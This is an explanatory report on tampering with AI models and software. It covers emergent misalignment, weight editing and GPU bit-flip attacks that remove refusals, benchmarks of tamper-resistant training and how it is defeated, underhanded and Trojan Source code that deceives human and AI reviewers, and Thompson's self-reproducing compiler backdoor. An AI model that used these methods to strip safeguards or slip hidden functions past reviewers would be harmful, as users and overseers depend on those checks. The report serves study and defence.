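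Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, however, reports stronger effects in larger models and gives this as part of the reason for calling the phenomenon "emergent". The two studies used different models, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so neither study settles whether size matters. On the original eight questions, their models scored zero on average after training on insecure code, even though the wider tests showed an increase in discrimination. Emergent misalignment is real, but an attacker could not rely on it, and a developer could not rule it out because a model scored zero on a short test.

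### Editing weights and flipping bits

Editing weights directly requires no training. Researchers found in 2024 that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one direction in the models' internal numbers, and that cancelling this direction removes most refusals. Refusal is therefore much closer to having a single location in the model than the model's aims are.

A cruder way to change a model's weights is to cause memory faults. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it for years in ordinary computers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They found eight bits they could flip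 on an NVIDIA A6000.

The effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends on the bit's position. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f, which together represent ±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 15). The weight 0.5 has e = 14 and f = 0. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to e, which changes the weight to 2^15, or 32,768.

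Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five well-known image classifiers. Two of the flips changed the top bit of an exponent, and one of these was enough to reduce ResNet50's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The other two changed the fraction and had almost no effect. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy.

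Users would soon notice a classifier that is nearly always wrong. To make a model unfriendly while it still works, an attacker has to choose which bits to flip. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, found that 5 to 25 well-chosen flips broke the refusals of ten open models in 80 to 98 per cent of cases, with little loss of ability. *TFL* (2026) describes a method that uses fewer than 50 flips to change a language model's answers to selected prompts while leaving its other answers mostly intact. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so cosmic rays would essentially never flip the right 25, and an accidental flip will either have little effect or cause obvious damage.

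The attack on the A6000 also required the attacker to be running programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error-correcting memory switched off. This type of memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flip. On the A6000 it takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Many systems run with it off. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA models, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

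Later attacks have weakened these reassurances. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports using bit flips to gain general control over a GPU's memory and then over the host computer, after which an attacker no longer depends on a few useful bits happening to be flippable. *GPUThor* (2026) presents an attack on GPUs with error correction switched on. A checksum reveals changes to a stored file, but one computed only before the weights were loaded would not catch any of these attacks.

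### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Models' resistance to tampering is hard to compare when each research group uses its own attacks and measure of harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Eight used fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data to represent accidental tampering by an honest developer. The ninth altered the model's internal numbers while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one.

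They scored the damage from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the attacks could seem more dangerous than they were. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, for example, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may agree to any request but be too incapable to help a criminal much.

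At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, with worst-case scores all above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful fine-tuning that built in tricks for getting round refusals gave the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, though much less. Size gave no protection. In a smaller trial, two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reached 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning.

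Qwen3 models that had been through the later stages of training were slightly more resistant to tampering than the raw versions. At 4 billion weights, the finished model's average score under malicious attack was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the raw one. In the Llama family, the raw models were more resistant, apparently because the finished models gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

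Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The best was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Another version, CRL, kept its abilities and held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but did no better than the ordinary model against malicious attacks.

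Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Careful tuning did help when they limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2 per cent of the data harmful. One defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That might matter where a company offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit what its customers do, but someone who has downloaded the model faces no such limits.

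### Training a model to resist

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests with its current weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep the model refusing even after someone changes those weights.

TAR does this by rehearsing attacks. At each step, the training program makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a, the training tries to minimise

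average over attacks of H(a(θ)) + λU(θ),

where H measures harmfulness, U measures loss of useful ability, and λ sets how much the second counts. The first term explains both the appeal of the method and its weakness, because it covers only the kinds of attack that the designers thought to rehearse.

SEAM, another defence, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The gradient of an error is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases that error fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and u the gradient of the error on useful ones. A small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful examples changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the error on useful examples by about −η(g · u). If g and u point in opposite directions, g · u is negative and the error on useful examples rises. SEAM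 trains the model to make g and u as nearly opposite as possible, so that fine-tuning it to do harm also ruins its performance on useful tasks.

Both defences are designed to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested them against direct editing of the weights, which does not follow a gradient and so does not trigger SEAM's trap. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests, from three standard sets, that versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the edit.

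| Set of requests | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave little protection, and TAR gave more. The "after" figures make the attack look more effective because they count a request as answered if any one of 96 variants of the edit worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the BeaverTails figures drop to 58 per cent for SEAM and 6 per cent for TAR. TAR's advantage is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Kuo and colleagues report 68 per cent for TAR on AdvBench and 77 per cent on HarmBench for what they describe as the same full search, far above the 33 per cent in the table.

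In another experiment, Kuo and colleagues compared five defences, adding RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster to TAR and SEAM. All five reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning. TAR cut it from 77 to 50 per cent, but most of the others cut it by only a few points. All remained vulnerable to direct editing, which succeeded 83 per cent of the time against TAR and 98 per cent against SEAM. The researchers also tried rehearsing the edit during training, as TAR rehearses fine-tuning. This cut the edit's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the method with TAR lowered the success rate to 43 per cent for fine-tuning and 67 per cent for editing. They conclude that a defence will stay breakable as long as it suppresses harmful knowledge without removing it.

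Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### What still protects a model after release

The simplest defence is to keep the weights private. The developer can then filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released the weights openly and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

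Keeping weights private does not stop all tampering, because companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o even though its weights were private. A company can check its customers' training data, but examples of insecure code contain no hateful or violent text for a filter to catch. Number sequences are even harder to filter. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after researchers removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

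Developers can also filter the original training data so that the model never acquires dangerous knowledge. Unlike a filter on its outputs, this protection stays with the model when someone downloads it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons risks, in one case using less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. But it failed in a test with gpt-oss, and it seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is also unclear how to filter out knowledge of hacking without losing the knowledge needed to defend against it. Filtering would probably do little against emergent misalignment, because giving malicious advice, for example about a marriage, requires no special expertise.

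A developer can test a model before release by fine-tuning it for harm, as an attacker would, and measuring what it can then do. The test does not make the weights safer, but its results can be a reason not to publish them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) argues that developers should set a lower threshold for concern when they plan an open release, because they cannot take back published weights, whereas they can still publish a closed model's weights later. Z.AI develops open models itself, and the framework also argues in their favor because outsiders can check a developer's claims and researchers can study how the models work. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which stops many attackers, but anyone who succeeds can share the altered copy with everyone else.

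Once a model's weights are public, anyone running a copy can switch off the developer's filters, and the developer can no longer recall the model or monitor its use. The only remaining protections are those built into the weights by filtering the training data and by tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such safeguard, so developers can at most make tampering harder.

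## Hiding a malicious function in readable source code

People can read source code, unlike a large model's weights, and in careful projects a second programmer reads every change before it goes in. Obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to follow, is a poor way to get a malicious function past that reviewer, who can reject a change just for being unclear. Underhanded code hides the function in code that is short, tidy and easy to follow, so the reviewer has no such reason to reject it.

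### A contest for innocent-looking code

The Underhanded C Contest, which gwern cited in the 2012 argument, began in 2005. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, set a simple task each time, and entrants wrote a C program that seemed to do it properly but secretly did something else as well, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from payments. The announcement of the Underhanded C Contest (2015) describes it as in many ways "the exact opposite" of an older contest for obfuscated C, in which entrants make their programs as hard to understand as they can.

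Short, readable entries scored higher, as did entries whose flaw could pass for an honest mistake even after someone found it. Outside the contest, a reviewer who finds such a flaw will probably correct it and move on, so its author keeps access to the code and can try again. Later investigators can't easily tell whether the flaw was deliberate either.

The 2015 task came from arms control. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material, such as plutonium, before its owner dismantles it. They can check by counting the gamma rays the warhead gives off at different energies, because plutonium produces a pattern of peaks that other materials can't imitate. The full pattern would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a program that compares it with a reference pattern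 and reports only yes or no. Entrants had to write a comparison that worked correctly in general but reported yes for a fake under some unusual condition that the inspected country could bring about. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, helped design the task and paid the $1,000 prize.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick. Computers represent the result of calculations such as 0/0 with a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and most comparisons with NaN are false. Suppose a program rejects a warhead if its score is below the threshold and otherwise accepts it. If the score is NaN, the program accepts the warhead, because "below the threshold" is false. Most of these entries did badly, because a division with no check for zero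 makes C programmers nervous. One entrant, Michael Dunphy, included a check but left out a single character, so its result never reached the code that needed it.

Other entries depended on the computer rather than on the warhead. Stephen Oman's program divided each count by the length of the scan, calculated from the start and end times. If someone set the clock back during the scan, the length became negative, which made all the counts negative and let the fake pass. Craver generally preferred flaws that the scanned object could trigger, since they need no access to the machine. But inspection experts told him that nobody could completely rule out tampering with the machine.

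### Sixty-six lines in three files

The winning program, by Linus Åkesson of Lund, Sweden, is 66 lines long. Åkesson (2016) published it in *Faking Fissile Material* with two documents, one presenting it as an honest detector and the other revealing the trick.

The first document reads like the work of a conscientious engineer. The program smooths the pattern, takes the difference between neighbouring values to bring out the peaks, and compares the position and relative height of those peaks with the reference. Åkesson points out that comparing shapes alone would pass a warhead containing only a small fraction of the expected material, so he adds a second test that requires the total radiation to be high enough. He recommends a threshold of 0.6 for a match, based on 1,000 simulated materials.

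The flaw is that two of the three files use different sizes for the same type of number. C can store a number with a fractional part in 8 bytes or in 4. The first file is a header, a list of definitions for other files to share, and it defines a type called float_t as 8 bytes long. The main file includes this header. The file that makes the final comparison instead uses the definition from a standard mathematical library, where float_t is normally 4 bytes long. The compiler translates the two files separately, so the conflicting definitions don't cause an error.

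Suppose the main file hands over four values, each stored in 8 bytes:

1000, 10, 100, 500

The comparison expects four numbers of 4 bytes each. It therefore stops halfway through the memory and splits each number that it does read into two:

4.48, 0, 2.56, 0

The zeros appear because an 8-byte number, like a model's 16-bit weights, stores its sign and exponent first and then its digits. Whole numbers below about a million need so few digits that the second half of the 8 bytes is all zero bits, which the program reads as the number 0. On many processors, the zero comes first in each pair, which makes no difference. The first half contains all the important information, but the 4-byte format divides the bits differently between exponent and digits, so the value changes. The effect is close to taking the eighth root. For example, 1000 is a hundred times as large as 10, but they become 4.48 and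 2.56, which differ by less than a factor of two. The program never compares the last two values, 100 and 500.

The smoothing could have spoiled this by producing long fractions that fill the empty half. Åkesson averaged 16 values at a time, which avoided the problem because dividing a binary number by a power of two adds no significant digits.

A cheating country could therefore leave a little plutonium in a fake warhead and bring the total radiation up to the required level by adding another radioactive material with peaks in the upper half of the energy range. The comparison ignores the upper half, and the flattening hides how weak the plutonium's peaks are. Åkesson simulated 1,000 crude fakes that each contained 10 per cent of the right material. Many failed, but a cheat can choose the best one, and Åkesson shows a fake that still passes at a threshold of 0.72. The second test, which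 he presented as protection against warheads with too little plutonium, does not stop it.

If an inspector found the flaw, Åkesson could say he had forgotten to include a header, a mistake programmers sometimes make. Craver wrote that, apart from the mismatch, "There is really nothing underhanded in the rest of the code!" A reviewer who checked the files one at a time could correctly conclude that each made sense.

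The result shows that readable code can hide a malicious function. It doesn't show how often such code would get through an ordinary review, because the judges knew that every entry contained a flaw and nobody tried the program on reviewers who didn't. asr's exception for programmers who want to be understood isn't much help to an inspector, who would first have to know that the programmer wanted that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, added in its announcement, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms inspections.

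### One equals sign in Linux

Someone had tried a simpler trick on a real system twelve years earlier. In C, "x == 0" tests whether x is zero, while "x = 0" sets x to zero. Confusing the two is one of the best-known mistakes in C.

The developers of Linux kept the master copy of its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a program called BitKeeper. Because some of them disliked BitKeeper, its maker, Larry McVoy's company BitMover, also maintained a copy in another system, CVS. On 5 November 2003, McVoy told the kernel's mailing list that somebody had modified the CVS copy directly, and that it looked as if someone had tried to break into the server (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*).

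The change added two lines to a function that programs call when they need to wait for something. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained them in Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). An expert reading quickly would take them for a routine check that returns an error when a program calls the function with a forbidden combination of options. Part of the check seemed to test whether the program's user number was 0, which belongs to root, the account that may do anything on the machine. But the line used "= 0", which sets the number to 0, instead of "== 0", which tests it. As a result, any program that used the forbidden combination gained complete control of the computer.

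Nothing would have gone visibly wrong either. C allows an assignment to be used as a condition, and tests the assigned value. Here the value was 0, which counts as false, so the function never returned the error.

BitMover detected the change but did not recognize it as a backdoor. McVoy explained that after each transfer, the company compared a checksum of the public copy with one from its internal copy. The altered file failed this check. The false entries in the file's history also lacked the link to the master copy that every genuine change carried, and they bore the name of a known developer, who denied making them. At first McVoy treated the matter as a nuisance and wrote, "It's not a big deal, we catch stuff like this". Others on the list then looked at the added lines, and when one of them suggested that they were a backdoor, McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that."

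In *Re*, another developer, Szepe (2003), noticed that extra parentheses around the assignment prevented a compiler warning. He took this as one more sign of intent, but it is weak evidence. A commenter on Felten's article pointed out that the code would not have compiled without the parentheses, and that programmers often put them around a comparison anyway.

The backdoor probably would not have reached users by this route. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, wrote in *Re* (2003) that changes entered a release only through BitKeeper or by email to him, and that the people who merged changes through BitKeeper would not have used the CVS copy. Another of Felten's commenters thought the attacker was hoping that a trusted developer would start from the CVS copy and unknowingly send the two lines to Torvalds along with other work. Torvalds said that changes to core files got at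 least a read-through and needed an explanation, but nobody knows whether that reading would have caught a missing equals sign.

Some commenters thought the change could have come from a tired programmer who had skipped the approval process. Others replied that forbidding this harmless combination of options only to root made no sense, and that an honest programmer would have owned up. The two lines alone could have passed for a mistake, but it was much harder to find an innocent explanation for why they were added outside the normal process. Nobody has identified the person responsible.

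### When the screen and the compiler disagree

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, then at the University of Cambridge, described an attack called Trojan Source, which, unlike the missing equals sign, can't be spotted by reading the screen carefully. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on securing AI programs that write code, quotes their description of source code that "appears different to a compiler and to the human eye".

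The attack uses a legitimate feature of Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a number. Because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and can be mixed with English, Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text. They change the order in which other characters appear on screen but not the order in which the file stores them, which is the order the compiler follows. Most compilers accept these invisible characters inside quoted text and inside comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler skips.

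Suppose the hospital pump's dose check comes right after a comment. An attacker could arrange the file so that the check appears after the comment on screen but is inside it in the stored order. The reviewer would then see a working dose limit, but the compiler would skip it.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand source code, lists three related tricks. Some characters are invisible, some make the display drop other characters, and some look identical to an ordinary letter but come from another alphabet. Two names that look the same on screen can therefore refer to different things.

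These tricks also affect people who supervise AI. A program that writes code may ask its user to approve a command that needs administrator rights, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* warns that the command on the screen may differ from the one they are approving.

Although people can't see the disguise, software can easily find it by searching the file for characters that don't belong there. In 2020, a year before Boucher and Anderson described the attack, Wheeler suggested allowing only plain characters in source code, or at least only those that readers can tell apart. This rule would inconvenience programmers who write comments in Arabic or Hebrew. Trojan Source is also harder to pass off as a mistake than a missing equals sign, since hardly anyone would rearrange a line this way by accident.

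### Forty programs that miscount votes

Six days after the attempt to put a backdoor in Linux, the computer scientist Douglas Jones called it a good example of what examiners of voting-machine software must be ready to catch. The journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded his message to a mailing list (McCullagh (2003), in *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*). The next year, Daniel Horn of Stanford University held the Obfuscated V Contest for programs that seem to count votes correctly but don't. It inspired Craver's contest.

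In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, Wheeler used 40 entries from the contest, two of them his own, to find out how much simple precautions could do. He chose five countermeasures and worked out which programs each would catch. For each measure, the last column of the table, counted from his detailed results, gives how many programs only that measure would have caught.

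| Countermeasure | Programs caught | Share of the 40 | Caught by this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on many of the compiler's warnings | 15 | 37.5% | 7 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 | 22.5% | 5 |
| Banning names that look like digits | 8 | 20% | 6 |
| Checking the use of memory while the program runs | 5 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Reformatting and colouring comments | 2 | 5% | 1 |

A macro replaces one piece of text with another before compiling, so an attacker can use it to give a familiar word a new meaning. The ban on names targeted the lowercase letter l, which can pass for the digit 1, and the capital letter O, which can pass for 0. In several entries, a line that appeared to add one vote added the value of a variable called l.

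Together the five measures caught 30 of the 40 programs. They should have caught one more, but the relevant compiler warning had a bug, which Wheeler reported. He judged that six of the remaining nine would make a reviewer suspicious, for example because they repeated a lot of code for no reason. The other three were neither caught nor suspicious. One of them was supposed to recognise a vote for Ralph Nader, a candidate in that year's presidential election, by a small n or a capital N. It tested for the small n twice, so votes entered with a capital went to "Other", and it would be hard to prove that this was not a typing error.

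The three programs that slipped through are among 31 of the 40 that can miscount on any day, and Wheeler notes that good tests could expose all 31. The other nine depend on the date, so that they can behave well until election day. The five measures caught seven of these, and Wheeler found the other two suspicious.

These results somewhat overstate how well the countermeasures work. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose them after looking at the programs, and the entrants had not tried to get around them. He ran the compiler on every program but judged the other measures mostly by reading the code. Some entries were also weak. On the other hand, he tried only five measures from a longer list. Another rule on that list, against reusing the names of standard library items, would probably have flagged Åkesson's header, which gives float_t a new meaning.

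In four cases, Wheeler found that the contest's notes were wrong or misleading, or that the attack was missing from what the organisers had published. The organisers blamed a swap between the letter O and a zero for the attack in Ryan Cumings's program. That swap was there, but the votes were miscounted because a misused arithmetic operator sent them all to the first two rows of a table. Travis Fisher's code was sound because he had put his attack in the compile command, and the notes left that command out. Geir Thomassen's program, as published, contained no attack, so Wheeler excluded it from the 40. The organisers got some explanations wrong even though they knew the programs were malicious, and a reviewer who doesn't know whether there is anything to find has a harder job.

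Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he went on. He suspected that practice helped, although the entries were also ordered from hardest to easiest, and he suggested training reviewers on examples. Such training will not cover every subject, however. Many winners of a similar contest for cryptography relied on subtle mathematical weaknesses in their methods that only a specialist is likely to notice.

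Developers can also change the language. After a contest for Solidity, a language for financial contracts that run on a blockchain, its developers used the entries to improve their tools and added warnings about some of the tricks. Wheeler argues that such measures don't have to be perfect, because an attacker has to write code that does one particular wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. Every rule makes that harder and raises the risk of exposure. He would publish some of the measures and keep the details of others private, so that an attacker could never be sure the code had passed them all.

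### AI as a reviewer

AI models now review a great deal of code. Boredom doesn't make them less attentive, but comments that misdescribe the code might mislead them. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a JavaScript contest, who admitted that he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested whether AI reviewers have the same weakness. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw, and asked eight models to find it. Each program came in several versions with identical code but different comments. In one version, the comments falsely stated that a security team had examined and approved the code.

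Without comments, the five commercial models found between 89 and 96 per cent of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 per cent and GPT-5.2 found 93. The three open-weight models did much worse, at 53 to 72 per cent. The false comments made little difference to any of the eight models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by one percentage point, while the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, improved from 53 to 58 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed four flaws it had found before and found four it had missed, which is consistent with chance.

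More elaborate deceptive comments, which named reviewers and cited real security standards, at first seemed to make the models more alert. Thornton traced most of this effect to his choice of programs. He had tried these comments only on the first 30 programs, which included none of the difficult Java examples, and the models did better on those 30 even without comments.

Deleting all comments before the review did not help DeepSeek Chat, one of the weaker commercial models, which found 93 per cent of the flaws with the false comments in place and 89 per cent with every comment removed. The best results came from first running a conventional program that searches code for known types of flaw and giving its findings to the model. This raised detection to 96.9 per cent and caught 27 of 57 earlier misses. But Thornton used only flaws that such programs can detect, so the findings were more helpful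 than they would be in practice.

The flaws that the models kept missing were hard for other reasons. Four of the five commercial models overlooked a login check whose running time reveals secret information. Three missed a program that checks a permission and acts on it a moment later, when the permission may have changed. Three also missed a set of Java access rules that are each correct but unsafe together. Åkesson's program is similar in that each of its files makes sense alone.

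None of the 100 programs was underhanded in Åkesson's sense, however. The comments were deceptive, but the code contained ordinary flaws that its author had not tried to disguise, and most files were 15 to 60 lines long. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the reply contained a suitable keyword, and he did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that uselessly reported every possible flaw in every program would have scored 100 per cent. He cites an earlier test in which 17 models were right more than 80 per cent of the time about whether code was vulnerable but less than 30 per cent of the time on detailed analysis. In another study he cites, misleading comments and names reduced models' performance by 23 per cent on average when the models had to reason about what code does, as a reviewer looking for underhanded code must.

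More capable models have appeared since February 2026, so the best reviewers available now would probably exceed Thornton's detection rates. But attackers have these models too. Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models*, found that AI can help conceal malicious code so well that 28 human reviewers did little better than guess. They advise software projects to focus more on who contributes and less on what the contribution looks like. BitMover's check in 2003 similarly ignored what the code meant and established only that the change had not come from the master copy. Such a check would not stop an attacker whom a project has come to trust, as happened with the compression software XZ Utils.

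## Compilers that add what the source does not contain

Underhanded code is visible in the source, even if a reviewer misses it. In his lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an altered compiler that inserts malicious code while compiling a program, so a reviewer can't find that code in the program's source. The compiler also passes the alteration on to new versions of itself.

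Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" about Multics, an early operating system, and asked his readers to help him find it. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), by two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell. An intruder who adds a backdoor by editing a binary leaves no trace in the source code, but recompiling the program removes the backdoor. Karger and Schell pointed out that an intruder could instead alter the compiler so that it recognises the most privileged part of the operating system and adds the backdoor whenever it compiles that part. The Multics compiler for the language PL/1 was itself written in PL/1, so it could pass the alteration on to its successors. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell judged that showing this kind of subversion had mattered considerably more than any single flaw they found in Multics.

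### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, which would need another copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. It also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

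Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson's program does the same, using a long list of characters in place of the quoted words. It can also contain any amount of extra material, which it copies too.

The second stage shows how a fact can stay in a compiler after it has been removed from the source code. C programmers write \n for a new line, and the compiler has to replace this with the corresponding number. Thompson's C compiler was itself a C program, so its source could define \n as \n. This seemingly circular definition works because the existing compiler binary already contains the number.

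Suppose a programmer now wants the compiler to recognise \v as a vertical tab. Defining \v as \v fails, because the existing binary does not recognise it. The programmer instead defines \v as 11, its ASCII code, then compiles the source and installs the result. The definition can then be changed to \v, and the source will compile. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler that compiled it. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

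In the third stage, the compiler retains malicious code in the same way. Thompson altered it to recognise the source of the Unix login program and compile it wrongly, so that the program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations, using the self-copying method from the first stage. He compiled this version, installed the binary and deleted both alterations from the source. From then on, the installed compiler turned the clean compiler source into another altered compiler.

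Let c(s, b) be the binary that compiler b produces from source s. If s is the compiler's clean source, G an honest binary and B the altered one, then

c(s, G) = G and c(s, B) = B.

Both binaries reproduce themselves from the same source, so an inspector cannot tell which one is installed by reading the source or recompiling it. Many developers have a new compiler compile itself and check that the result stays the same. This catches many accidental errors, but both G and B pass the test.

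If B targeted the hospital pump instead of the login program, the pump could deliver an overdose even after reviewers had read all the source code of both the pump and the compiler and found the limit of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram in place. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however carefully anyone inspects the source.

### What happened to the experiment

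Thompson had actually built such a compiler, but he did not publish the code. In 2023 he mentioned after a talk that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox asked, and received 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Dates in an older copy, found on tapes saved by Thompson's colleague Dennis Ritchie, show that the code was finished by June 1975. Cox ran it in a simulator of the old Unix system. The unaltered compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918, about a fifth more. The altered compiler was still that size after he recompiled it from clean source. Cox was surprised by how little code the attack needed. He also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler.

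Thompson had tried his compiler on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group at Bell Labs, who copied it without knowing what it contained. For years people said, as Schneier (2006) does in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, that the victims never noticed. In this version of the story, they missed it even when they used a disassembler, which turns a binary into readable instructions, because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

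The people involved remember it differently. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list, Thompson (2021) wrote that the compiler grew by a byte when the group recompiled it, then by another byte the next time. They experimented until they broke the self-copying part. "The extra byte was my bug," he added, and he was not sure they ever realised what was going on. In the same thread, Linderman (2021) recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the names in the compiler's binary and found a routine that did not appear in the source. McIlroy (2021) praised the group for finding the Trojan horse when they were not looking for one.

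The group clearly noticed that something was wrong, but it is uncertain whether they recognised an attack, since the accounts are memories of events more than 45 years earlier. The surviving code targets only the login program and the compiler, so it does not support the story about the disassembler. However, Thompson did not keep the buggy version that PWB had. There was also a rumour that the backdoor had escaped to the company BBN, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Cox rejects this, partly because the code accepts the secret password only for an existing account.

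Attackers have tampered with development tools since then, mostly by simpler means. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which developers used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit added malicious code to their apps, more than 4,000 of them by one estimate, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. The attackers did not need a self-copying compiler, because developers installed the counterfeit themselves. Wheeler also found one report of an attack like Thompson's outside a demonstration. Mike Stute, a programmer, wrote online that a former graduate student had altered a compiler so that it re-infected itself and put a backdoor into the login program, but there seems to be no other evidence for this.

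### Compiling the compiler twice

Security specialists long assumed that there was no defence against Thompson's attack. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested one in a few sentences, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it into a method with a proof and tests. The method needs a second, independent compiler. Suppose that A is the suspect binary, that s is its source, and that its makers say they produced A by having the compiler compile itself. A tester with a second compiler, T, then does the following:

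1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with the new compiler. The result is c(s, c(s, T)).
3. Compare this second result with A, bit for bit.

The first result will almost certainly differ from A, because two untampered compilers choose different instructions for the same source. But if A is untampered, the first result and A both do what s specifies. In Wheeler's example, two compilers turn a small program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different binaries, and both binaries print 4. In the test, the program is a compiler, so its output is another binary. When the first result compiles s, it must therefore produce the same output as an untampered A would, which is A itself.

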